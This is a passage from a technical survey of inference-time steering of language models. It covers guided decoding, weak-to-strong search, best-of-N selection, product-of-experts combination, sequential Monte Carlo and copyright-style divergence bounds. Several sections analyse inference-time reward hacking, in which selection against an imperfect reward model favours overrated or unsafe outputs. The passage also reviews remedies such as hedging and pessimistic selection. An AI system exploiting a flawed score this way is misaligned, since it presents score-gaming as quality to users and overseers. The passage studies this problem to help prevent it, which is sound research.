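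Zhu and colleagues' headline figure obscures this trade-off. They count a response as a win if it is better on both measures, a loss if it is worse on both, and a tie otherwise, then subtract losses from wins. They call this standard strict, but apart from the few exact ties, the result is the average of the two columns, because a response that is better on one measure and worse on the other cancels out in that average too. Their largest safety improvement over MARA, 15.6 points, is for Mistral v0.1 on SafeRLHF, where harmlessness fell.

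The models that judged the responses had also provided the supervisor's training signal, so their scores could favour whatever the supervisor had learned from them. With GPT-4 as the judge instead, the Mistral v0.1 comparison on SafeRLHF also showed a large gain in helpfulness (25.8) and a small loss in harmlessness (−2.0).

The choice of positions matters. TUSA (Trust-based Uncertainty Sparse Alignment) beat a version that consulted the supervisor equally often but at random positions by an average of 6 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark. But confidence seems to explain less of the gain than the method's name suggests. Gating on confidence alone improved on MARA by 0 to 4.5 points, depending on the threshold. Adding the rarity score raised the improvement to between 4.5 and 11 points, even though that score comes from a fixed word list and doesn't depend on either model's predictions.

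### Whose confidence opens the gate

Nudging depends on the generator's confidence, so it can't correct a generator that is confidently wrong. In the three-token example, the generator gives A a probability of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.4, the software writes A without using the small tuned model, which gives B a much higher probability than A. In Fei and colleagues' measurements, even a threshold of 0.5 missed up to a fifth of the shifted positions, and the lower thresholds they used in practice would miss more.

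The paper acknowledges that its method assumes a well-calibrated generator. Tuning tends to damage calibration, so the gate would be less reliable on a generator that has already been tuned.

Weak-to-Strong Decoding also uses the generator's probabilities, but for the small model's tokens rather than the generator's own. If the draft contains B, the generator's probability of 0.30 for it helps keep the small model writing. So when the generator gives a different token a high probability, the small model writes for longer. The method's weakness is that nothing checks the generator after it takes over.

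TUSA can override the generator no matter how confident the generator is, provided that a better token is among its likely candidates. It misses errors that the supervisor is uncertain about, and may also miss errors that depend on a common word such as "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence but has a low rarity score. Zhu and colleagues reply that a sufficiently confident verdict can make up for low rarity, though such verdicts are uncommon with this supervisor.

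When both models are uncertain, Nudging inserts the small model's word regardless of the probability that model gives it, whereas TUSA usually keeps the generator's token.

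## Can a reference model's likelihoods pick the best of several candidates?

A reference model can also steer generation by choosing among several texts that the generator has written as usual. These candidates can be complete responses or *chunks* of perhaps 30 tokens. How well this works depends on the score used to rank them.

### Likelihood and log-ratio

The simplest way to score candidates is by the probability the reference model gives each one, but this favours short texts. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg and Byrne searched exhaustively for a model's most probable translation of each sentence in a standard English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, it was an empty string. Translation software had mostly avoided this problem because its ordinary search rarely found the most probable output.

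Dividing the log-probability by length removes the bias toward short texts but not toward bland ones. In the original contrastive decoding experiments, repetitive text had a much higher average log-probability per token than human writing.

Raw likelihood can still work when the candidates are similar in length and a search has already removed the weak ones. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a search whose candidates all have the same number of steps. It proves that, under certain assumptions and with enough samples, picking the most probable candidate at the end gets arbitrarily close to the best response.

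The log-ratio of a reference pair measures how much tuning raised a text's probability. Suppose the small tuned model gives chunk X a log-probability of −12 and the untuned model gives it −15, while chunk Y gets −9 and −9.5. Y scores higher on likelihood, since its probability under the tuned model is about 20 times that of X. But tuning made X about 20 times as probable as before and Y only 1.6 times, so X has the higher log-ratio, 3 compared with 0.5. Y might be a stock opening that is highly probable under both models. The log-ratio largely cancels out whatever makes a text probable under both models, including its brevity.

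The cancellation isn't perfect because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a longer text can build up a more extreme score in either direction. *TreeBoN* (2024) lists several corrections, such as dividing the sum by length or weighting each token 5% less than the one before. With the second correction, the hundredth token has less than 1% of the first token's weight.

### Weak-to-strong search

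Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use the log-ratio to choose among chunks while the response is still unfinished. The software keeps W partial responses at a time and works as follows:

1. The generator continues each partial response in K different ways, sampling L tokens each time. This gives W × K candidates.
2. The small tuned and untuned models both read each candidate from the beginning of the response, and the software computes its log-ratio.
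3. The software keeps the W candidates with the highest log-ratios and discards the rest.
4. It repeats these steps until all W responses are complete, then returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

Two familiar methods are limiting cases of this one. If W is 1 and the chunks have no length limit, the generator writes K complete responses and the software picks one, which is *best-of-N* selection with N = K. If each chunk is a single token and the software considers the whole vocabulary, the method becomes ordinary beam search on the small pair's score. The generator then has no influence, because it only supplies samples and none are needed.

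Best-of-N sampling keeps the output close to the generator's distribution. Because it can only choose among N samples, it can make a response at most N times as probable as it was under the generator. Choosing chunk by chunk loosens this limit. With W = 1 and K = 4, each choice can raise a chunk's probability up to fourfold, so over ten chunks the limit is 4¹⁰, or about a million. The same number of samples therefore gives much more control over the text, but a faulty score can also do more damage.

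The small models can read each chunk as plain text, so the method does not require a shared vocabulary. It also does not need the generator's probabilities, but the generator must be able to continue a partly written response, as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct could. Zhou and colleagues used chunks of 100 tokens with that model instead of the usual 30, because OpenAI's interface had to process the whole text again for every new chunk. If an interface returns only finished responses, only best-of-N is possible.

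The test used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with one of its own. The guides were two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, a Zephyr pair and a Tulu 2 pair. Each pair consisted of a model before and after preference training. On their own, the tuned guides had win rates of only 13.2% and 9.5%. The table gives win rates adjusted for length. Best-of-N and search each used 16 samples for the two smallest generators and 4 for the others.

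| Generator | Alone | Zephyr, best-of-N | Zephyr, search | Tulu, best-of-N | Tulu, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

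These generators are far behind current models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a guide can improve a much better model. The Tulu guide scored lower than every generator in the table, and preference training had raised its own win rate by only 0.4 points. Yet the log-ratio between its likelihoods after and before that training raised Llama 3 70B's win rate by 4.7 points.

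Much of the gain came from simply choosing among complete responses. With GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and the Zephyr guide, choosing the best of four accounted for 3.6 of the 4.1 points. Searching by chunks added a further 0.5 to 3.5 points in each of the ten comparisons. With 805 prompts, some of these differences could be due to chance, but a real effect is likely because all ten were positive.

Zhou and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning with the same pairs on the two Llama 2 models. Even at the best strength they found, proxy-tuning changed win rates by only −1.0 to 0.4 points. The log-ratio was more useful for choosing text than for adjusting logits when the generator already followed instructions well.

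The best way to divide a fixed number of samples depended on the task. In separate experiments, a GPT-2 pair with 124 million parameters guided larger models in writing positive film reviews and summarising online posts. With 16 samples per round, keeping one partial review and continuing it in 16 ways worked best. For summaries, keeping eight and continuing each in two ways worked better. Search clearly beat proxy-tuning on summaries but lost to it on reviews, where replacing a word such as "hate" with "love" is often enough to make the review positive.

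### Can an opening's score predict the ending?

Step 3 discards responses before anyone knows how they would have ended, so the log-ratio of an opening has to predict the quality of the finished text. Zhou and colleagues argue that it does. Their argument begins with the implicit-reward result used to justify proxy-tuning, in which the tuned model's probability for a complete response is the untuned model's probability times exp(r / β) / Z. Adding this up over every possible ending of a given opening yields

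log-ratio of the opening = ln( average of exp(r / β) over the untuned model's endings ) − ln Z

Z is the same for every opening, so ranking openings by log-ratio also ranks them by predicted future reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a prediction a *value function*, and they usually have to train one separately. Here the small pair provides it without extra training.

But the average is over endings written by the small model, while in weak-to-strong search the generator writes the ending. Suppose one opening of a solution sets up an equation and another starts with a guess. The small model would reach the right answer 10% of the time from the equation and 30% of the time from the guess, so even a perfectly accurate log-ratio is higher for the guess. If the generator would succeed 80% of the time from the equation and 30% from the guess, the search discards the better opening.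 Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not achieve the predicted reward and treat the log-ratio as an approximation.

The approximation should be worst near the start. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) analyses a similar chunk-by-chunk search, in which the log-ratio compares different contexts. Its bound on the error from ignoring the rest of the text grows with the number of tokens still to come. In a 300-token response with 30-token chunks, that is 270 tokens at the first choice and none at the last. The score of a complete response is the implicit reward itself, so best-of-N, which scores only complete responses, doesn't rely on the value-function claim.

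Beam search can fail even when the value function guiding it has no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which such a search rejects every response with the right first token by the halfway point. For a response of H tokens, this happens at any beam width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), which is over 500,000 when H is 40. The search fails because the value function averages over possible endings, so an opening with one excellent ending can rank below an opening with many mediocre ones.

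The best practical evidence comes from *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers. It compares the log-ratio with a network trained to predict a response's final reward from its opening. The researchers used each to choose among candidate chunks on AlpacaEval 2, with Tulu models as the reference pair.

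| Generator | Alone | Search by log-ratio | Search by trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.0 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.9 | 18.6 | 19.3 |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the trained predictor was built on a newer model, Llama 3. But the predictor also did better on film reviews and summaries, where both scores came from the same small GPT-2 model. The log-ratio worked better for adjusting individual tokens, though. Overall, the log-ratio seems to be a usable but mediocre forecast. It is unclear how much of its weakness comes from a different model writing the ending, because Liu and colleagues trained their predictor on existing responses, not on the generator's own continuations.

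The results on chunk length are consistent with this explanation. Short chunks worked best for film reviews, where a cheerful opening suggests a positive review whichever model writes the rest. Chunks of intermediate length worked better for summaries, where the opening is a weaker sign of how good the whole will be.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

Using an imperfect score to pick the best candidate creates a further problem. The highest-scoring candidate is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high. Economists call this the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

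Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. The share of the winner's advantage that is real is then, on average,

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and scoring error have equal variance, half of the top candidate's apparent advantage is error. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 candidates scores 2.5 above average, but its quality is only 1.25 above average. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. In this simple case, extra candidates help less than they seem to but never do harm. Quality can fall with more candidates only if errors are larger among bad candidates or concentrated among the highest scores.

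Most research on picking the best of several candidates uses *reward models*, which are networks trained to score responses. The reasoning also applies to other imperfect scores, including log-ratios, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats as the less reliable kind of reward.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln n). If correct answers have the higher mean score, they win when n is small. If wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, they win eventually, because their best score rises faster. Setting the two equal gives the turning point:

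n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

With a difference in means of 1, n* is about 23 if the standard deviations differ by 0.4 and about 260 if they differ by 0.3. A small change in the reward model's behaviour can therefore change the safe number of candidates about tenfold. The formula gives a rough estimate of where the wrong answers catch up, and accuracy may peak at a different number.

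Yano and colleagues checked these conditions with six reward models, which scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for an eventual decline appear to be common.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming bell curves. They prove an upper limit on how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, it is

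shortfall ≤ C / N + √N × ε

C is large when the generator rarely writes the kind of response one wants, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the generator's responses. As N grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good response, but the second rises because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the terms are 0.04 and 0.07 for 50 candidates, and 0.002 and 0.32 for 1,000. Huang and colleagues also show that in some cases the actual loss grows like the second term.

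Weak-to-strong search used only 4 to 16 candidates per round. By these standards, that number looks safe for choosing among complete responses, but it may not be safe here because the method selects again at every chunk. Zhou and colleagues warn that stronger steering can over-optimise the score.

### Hedging and pessimism

The most direct remedy is to stop sampling before accuracy starts to fall. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores seen so far, treat the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stop once the number of candidates reaches the estimated n*. The method doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. It raised accuracy and saved computation on problems where best-of-N accuracy declines as candidates are added, but didn't improve accuracy on the others. It also fails when wrong answers have the higher average score, because it then treats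 their curve as that of the correct answers.

Another approach is to rely less on the highest score. In *soft best-of-N*, the software draws a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(s × score). Setting s = 0 makes every candidate equally likely, and a very large s gives ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this restraint *hedging*. They prove that, for best-of-N and a broad family of related methods, as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the point where it reverses.

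In one of their experiments, the score was exactly right for 95% of responses and ranked the top 5% in reverse. Among 50 candidates, there is a 92% chance that at least one comes from that top 5%, in which case best-of-N selects a response from that group. With about 50 or more candidates, the best value of s gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. But HedgeTune needs true quality scores for a sample of responses, for instance from a more expensive judge. Someone who relies on a small reference pair because nothing better is available won't have these scores.

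Huang and colleagues' method is more *pessimistic*, meaning that it guards against scores that are too high. It subtracts a threshold from each score, treats negative results as zero, and picks a response with probability proportional to what is left. The threshold depends on a setting, β. For four candidates with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and β = 1, the threshold is 1.67 and the chances of selection are 0, 8, 33 and 58%. A larger β makes these chances more even. For any fixed β, the method's performance guarantee holds however many candidates the generator writes.

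They tested this on school word problems with 8,192 candidates from Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single response, in per cent.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism prevented the loss, but the gain of 0.9 is within the margin of error, so selection produced no clear improvement. Pessimism made no clear difference with the two strongest reward models. Using a better reward model helped much more than using a poor one pessimistically. The comparison slightly favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report results for its best value of β but did not choose the best N for best-of-N.

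Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this method discourages all unusual responses equally, including good ones. They instead penalise candidates individually. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representations of typical responses. If the network reproduces a candidate's representation badly, the candidate is probably unlike the responses the reward model can score reliably, so they subtract a penalty from its score. The next table shows accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, first at the number of candidates that gives the highest accuracy and then at 512.

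| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, it worked better alone, because the reward model's scores made the choice worse. Selecting by the penalty alone means taking the response most typical of the generator, which is close to the old rule of taking the most probable one. This works better than including the reward model's scores when those scores are bad enough.

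In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a long, step-by-step response to a problem about laundry halved the wrong person's amount and arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 responses. With the penalty, it ranked 996th, apparently in part because it did not end in the required format. The network had learned from responses to GSM8K's training problems, so this kind of penalty may work there partly by recognising the usual layout.

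Hedging also has a mixed record outside language. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots and finds that a larger N again favoured actions with over-optimistic scores. Soft best-of-N with 75 candidates helped only modestly. No single setting was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations of safety constraints across the types of scoring error tested.

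## Does combining models at each token give the combination one wants over whole texts?

Proxy-tuning and the other logit methods combine models one token at a time and rescale the result at every step. Because of this rescaling, multiplying two models' probabilities token by token differs from multiplying their probabilities for the whole text. Without it, the two would be the same, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The token-level version can often produce texts that one of the models would hardly ever write.

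### How rescaling hides a dead end

Suppose two models suggest dishes for a menu. One avoids meat, the other avoids dairy, and we want a dish that suits both. Both models give "Grilled" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Lentil" 0.4. After "Grilled", the meat-free model gives "cheese" 0.99 and "chicken" 0.01, while the dairy-free model gives "cheese" 0.01 and "chicken" 0.99. After "Lentil", both give "soup" 0.9 and "stew" 0.1.

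| Dish | Meat-free model | Dairy-free model | Multiplied at each word | Multiplied over the whole dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilled cheese | 59.4% | 0.6% | 34.6% | 2.6% |
| Grilled chicken | 0.6% | 59.4% | 34.6% | 2.6% |
| Lentil soup | 36.0% | 36.0% | 30.4% | 93.7% |
| Lentil stew | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

At the first word, the products are 0.36 for "Grilled" and 0.16 for "Lentil", so rescaling gives "Grilled" a probability of 69%. The models' disagreement appears only at the second word, where "cheese" and "chicken" each have a product of 0.0099. Rescaling raises both to 0.5 and discards their sum. That sum, 0.0198 compared with 0.82 after "Lentil", was the only sign that no continuation of "Grilled" is likely under both models.

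If S is the sum of the products at a step before rescaling, then

token-level probability of a text = product of the models' probabilities for the text / (S₁ × S₂ × … × S_T)

The token-level method multiplies the models' probabilities for each possible next token, then divides by the sum of those products so that the results add up to 1. This sum is small when the models disagree about the next token, and dividing by a smaller sum scales the products up more. The whole-text method divides every text by the same total, so the token-level method gives too much probability to texts that contain points of disagreement. Proxy-tuning also multiplies and rescales at each token, so it only approximates the ideal tuned distribution over whole responses.

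Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that choosing token by token gives exactly the desired combination over whole texts if the score of each partial text is the average score of all the texts that could follow from it. In the menu example, if the meat-free model finishes the dish, the dairy-free model's probability for the result averages 0.012 after "Grilled" and 0.33 after "Lentil". Using these averages would give "Lentil" a 95% chance at the first word. But computing them for real text would mean summing over every possible ending.

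### The physicist who is also an author

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of combination using GPT-2 in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They looked for completions that were probable after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions with a beam search guided by the token-level product, then scored each one under both kinds of combination.

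The token-level scores gave relatively more probability to "a great guy", and the whole-text scores gave more to "Carl Sagan", an astronomer who wrote popular books. Words such as "a" and "my" are probable openings after either prompt, so the token-level method favours them, even though they lead to completions that are improbable as a whole.

As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under a joint prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text scores correlated with the joint prompt's probabilities at 0.958, while the token-level scores correlated at 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

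The size of this gap may be partly an artefact of the search, which selected completions with high token-level scores. Restricting a score to a narrow range tends to lower its correlation with other variables. The experiment also used only one pair of prompts and a small model from 2019. But the error is in the direction the formula predicts.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

The formula also suggests a repair, since multiplying each text's token-level probability by its sums restores the whole-text product. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, describe these sums as a form of hindsight, because they penalise a text for having been hard to continue. *Sequential Monte Carlo* applies the penalty while the text is still unfinished:

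1. The software starts several partial texts, called *particles*, each with a weight of 1.
2. It extends each one by a token drawn from the token-level combination, and multiplies that text's weight by S.
3. If the weights have become too unequal, it *resamples*. It draws a new set of the same size from the current texts, in proportion to their weights, and then makes the weights equal. Promising texts tend to multiply and poor ones to disappear.
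4. Once every text is complete, it picks one in proportion to the final weights.

Suppose ten particles are generating menu dishes, and seven start with "Grilled" and three with "Lentil". After the second word, each grilled dish has a weight of about 0.01 and each lentil dish 0.43. The three lentil dishes therefore have 95% of the total weight, close to their share under the whole-text product.

Chan and colleagues use the *effective sample size* to decide when to resample. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 3.3, so the ten texts are equivalent to about three equally weighted ones. Chan and colleagues resample when the effective sample size falls below 90% of the number of particles.

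With a single particle, the method is the same as token-level combination. As the number of particles grows, the output approaches the whole-text distribution. Beam search instead looks for the most probable text, so it favours short ones. In one of Lew and colleagues' examples, a wide beam search completed "The Fed says" with just "no".

### What the extra computation buys

The software already computes S to rescale, so the correction itself adds almost no computation. The extra time comes from running the models on many partial texts. Chan and colleagues timed Llama 3.1 8B writing JSON, a format for structured data. With one prompt, it took 0.33 seconds per example. Combining two prompts took 1.9 seconds at the token level, 4.6 seconds using sequential Monte Carlo with 10 particles, and 19.5 seconds with 75 particles.

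The gain in accuracy was modest. When Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, sorted lists of words, multiplying the prompts' probabilities at each token was 26.2% accurate, the same as the better prompt alone. Using ten particles raised this to 28.5%, though the margins of error overlap slightly. In general, accuracy rose with the first few particles and was stable beyond ten, while the match to the whole-text distribution levelled off at about 10 to 25 particles.

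Resampling contributed little. Results with different resampling thresholds, including never resampling, differed by at most 0.8 points, so most of the improvement came from the weights. Loula and colleagues did find resampling useful when they steered a model with external checks, such as running unfinished code on a test case. A failed test is a clearer reason to drop a text than a mild disagreement between two prompts. Their method outperformed ones that checked only finished texts, even with a fifth to a tenth as many particles.

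Ten particles may also be too few for long texts. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem that, without resampling, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. A divergence of 3 requires roughly 20 samples, and a divergence of 6 roughly 400. Divergence can build up over a text, and Chan and colleagues did not test models that write long chains of reasoning.

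### Products and averages

Multiplication is only one way to combine probabilities. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.4. The first gives one wrong answer 0.5 and another 0.1, and the second reverses those two. Averaging leaves the right answer at 0.4. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each answer raises it to 0.67 after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, while taking the larger lowers it to 0.29. Multiplying the square roots of the probabilities and rescaling gives 0.47. The square roots ensure that combining a model with itself changes nothing. Products and minimums help here because the models agree on the right answer but make different mistakes. If both made the same mistake, none of these rules would help.

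The choice between the product and the average also corresponds to the two directions of KL divergence. The product minimises the average divergence of the combination from the models. That divergence is infinite if the combination allows any text that one model rules out, so the product excludes such texts. The average minimises the divergence of the models from the combination, so it has to cover every text that either model might generate.

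Chan and colleagues compared these rules on five tasks, using ten particles and 100 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of probability assigned to correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Better single prompt | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Database queries | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
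| JSON | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| School word problems | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

Across these tasks and three models, the product beat the average in 14 of 15 cases and tied in the other. It beat the better single prompt in only eight. Combining prompts helped most on examples where both prompts did moderately well, and helped little where one prompt already succeeded or both failed.

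An exact average gives each correct answer the mean of the models' probabilities, so its expected accuracy in this test is the mean of theirs and cannot exceed that of the best model. On database queries, however, the approximate average scored 39.3, while the two prompts scored 36.8 and 36.9 on their own. The extra 2.4 points must come from the approximation, and they are about half the product's gain on the same task. The consistent ranking of the rules is therefore better evidence than the size of any one gain.

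### Models that split text differently

All these calculations require a shared vocabulary, which models from different families often lack. Weak-to-strong search avoids the problem by scoring whole chunks. Another approach converts each model's predictions into probabilities for the next *byte*, the unit in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three.

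Adding up the probabilities of all tokens that start with a given letter, the obvious way to get that letter's probability, fails when the text so far ends inside a word. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Hello wor". OLMo 2 1B learned "world" as a single token, so after a separate token for "wor" it gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005. That is about a sixtieth of the 0.03 it gives "world" after "Hello" alone, even though the text now contains more of the word.

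A correct conversion from token to character probabilities must include every token sequence that spells out the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end. After "Hello, worl", the probability that the next letter is "d" is the total probability of the sequences that continue with "d", divided by the total for all of them. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) count 36,608 such sequences for this text under GPT-2. One of them, ending in the token for "world", has 98% of the total probability.

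The number of token sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so Vieira and colleagues keep only the most probable groups. Keeping more than about eight groups reduced the error very little. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, instead use the fact that a standard tokenizer splits any text in only one way. They discard sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. The model gives these sequences very little probability. Hayase and colleagues' faster version of this approach needs an average of only 0.72 extra tokens of computation to handle a 100-character passage correctly.

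Writing byte by byte is still slow, because the model has to run for every byte. In Hayase and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B slowed from 183 bytes a second to 37. Combining two different models with ten particles took Chan and colleagues 76 to 155 seconds per example, compared with less than five when the tokens matched. Working in bytes also means rescaling after every letter, so a dead end can now arise inside a single word. (Anchored Decoding, which limits how far a generator departs from a trusted model, also has a byte-level version.)

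When Phan and colleagues averaged the byte probabilities of two programming models, the combination solved 42.1% of a set of Python exercises, compared with 38.4% for the better model alone. On school word problems, where the two models scored far apart, at 61.5 and 39.0, the average scored 55.8. Hayase and colleagues averaged three small models and beat the best of them on five of seven tasks.

These gains don't contradict the limit on averages, because that limit applies to sampling and both groups used greedy decoding. In the example with three answers, each model alone ranks a wrong answer first, with probability 0.5. After averaging, the right answer leads by 0.4 to 0.3, so greedy decoding chooses it. Chan and colleagues' comparison therefore does not settle whether products are better under greedy decoding.

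Byte conversion also lets a reference pair steer a generator from another family. Hayase and colleagues applied proxy-tuning to the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, using the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B.

| Benchmark | 8B untuned | 1B tuned | 8B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general instructions), win rate | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (school word problems), % correct | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
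| MMLU, % correct | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The steered model clearly beat the small tuned one on two of the three benchmarks, even though the software rescaled after every byte and made no whole-text correction. In proxy-tuning, S is exactly 1 wherever tuning has left the small model's predictions unchanged, so rescaling can distort the result only at positions where the tuned and untuned small models differ.

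## Can a trusted model's likelihoods set a guaranteed limit?

Capping the combined system's divergence from a trusted model limits how far the text can stray from what that model would write. Proxy-tuning and related methods pull the generator towards a reference model's preferences without setting such a limit. With a cap, if the trusted model would almost never write a certain kind of text, the combined system can't write it often either, however likely the generator is to write it.

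### Near access-freeness

The idea comes from United States copyright law, under which a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) turns this requirement into a condition on probabilities. For each protected work, it uses a model trained without that work, which could reproduce it only by chance. A generator is *near access-free* if, for every prompt, its distribution over whole outputs diverges from that model's by no more than a set limit, K.

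The strict version uses the *maximum divergence*, which is the largest log-ratio over all possible outputs. If it is at most K, no text is more than e^K times as probable as it is under the trusted model. Adding this up over any set of bad texts gives

probability of a bad text ≤ e^K × its probability under the trusted model

Nobody has to define or recognise the bad texts, because the bound holds for every possible set of them. If the trusted model produces something harmful once in a billion responses and K is 10, the system produces it at most once in about 45,000. (Vyas and colleagues measure the budget in bits, which makes the factor 2^K. Natural logarithms give *nats*, which the rest of this section uses.)

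When a budget is set per token, the total allowance grows with the length of the text. An allowance of 0.1 nats per token lets each token become at most 11% more probable than under the trusted model. Over 100 tokens, the total is 10 nats, which lets the whole text become about 22,000 times more probable. Over 200 tokens, the factor is nearly 500 million.

A looser version limits the KL divergence, which is an average, so rare outputs can far exceed the limit. Suppose the trusted model gives a passage a probability of e^−200. A maximum-divergence limit of 100 nats would hold the passage's probability to at most e^−100. Under a KL limit of 100 nats, however, a system could recite the passage half the time and copy the trusted model the other half, because the log-ratio would still average about 100. Vyas and colleagues therefore prove a useful bound for the KL version only when the log-ratio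 rarely strays far from its average.

One way to build a near access-free model is to split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, then train a model on each half. The combined model gives each text the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that they sum to 1. For example, suppose each model reproduces a different memorised work half the time, and the two models otherwise have the same output distribution. The combined model then never reproduces either work, and its divergence from each model is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

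Computing this minimum over every possible text is impractical. The paper's alternative is to sample complete drafts from any model and keep the first whose log-ratio to each trusted model is below a threshold. Discarding drafts makes the remaining ones more probable, so the guaranteed limit is the threshold plus ln(1 / share of drafts accepted). If only 1% are accepted, the limit is 4.6 nats above the threshold.

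### Anchored Decoding

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, enforce a budget while the text is being written. The generator is a large model that has memorised parts of books, and the trusted model is a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The method works as follows:

1. The user sets an allowance per token, k, and a maximum length. Multiplying them gives the total budget, K.
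2. The software checks whether the generator seems to have memorised the prompt. It computes the log-ratio of the generator to the trusted model at each token of the prompt, averages the five largest positive values and subtracts the result from the budget. After the opening line of a famous novel, the response therefore starts in debt, and the trusted model writes alone until the allowance has paid it off.
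3. At each new token, the software may spend k plus whatever earlier tokens left unspent.
4. If the generator's KL divergence from the trusted model is within that amount, the software uses the generator's probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, it uses a weighted geometric mean, (generator's probability)^(1 − v) × (trusted model's probability)^v, rescaled, with the smallest weight v that meets the limit.
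5. The software samples a token and deducts the divergence it used.

The weighted mean is the distribution closest to the generator's that the limit allows. The divergence of a whole text is the expected sum of the per-step divergences, so the total stays within K. Rescaling at every token doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the software measures each divergence after rescaling.

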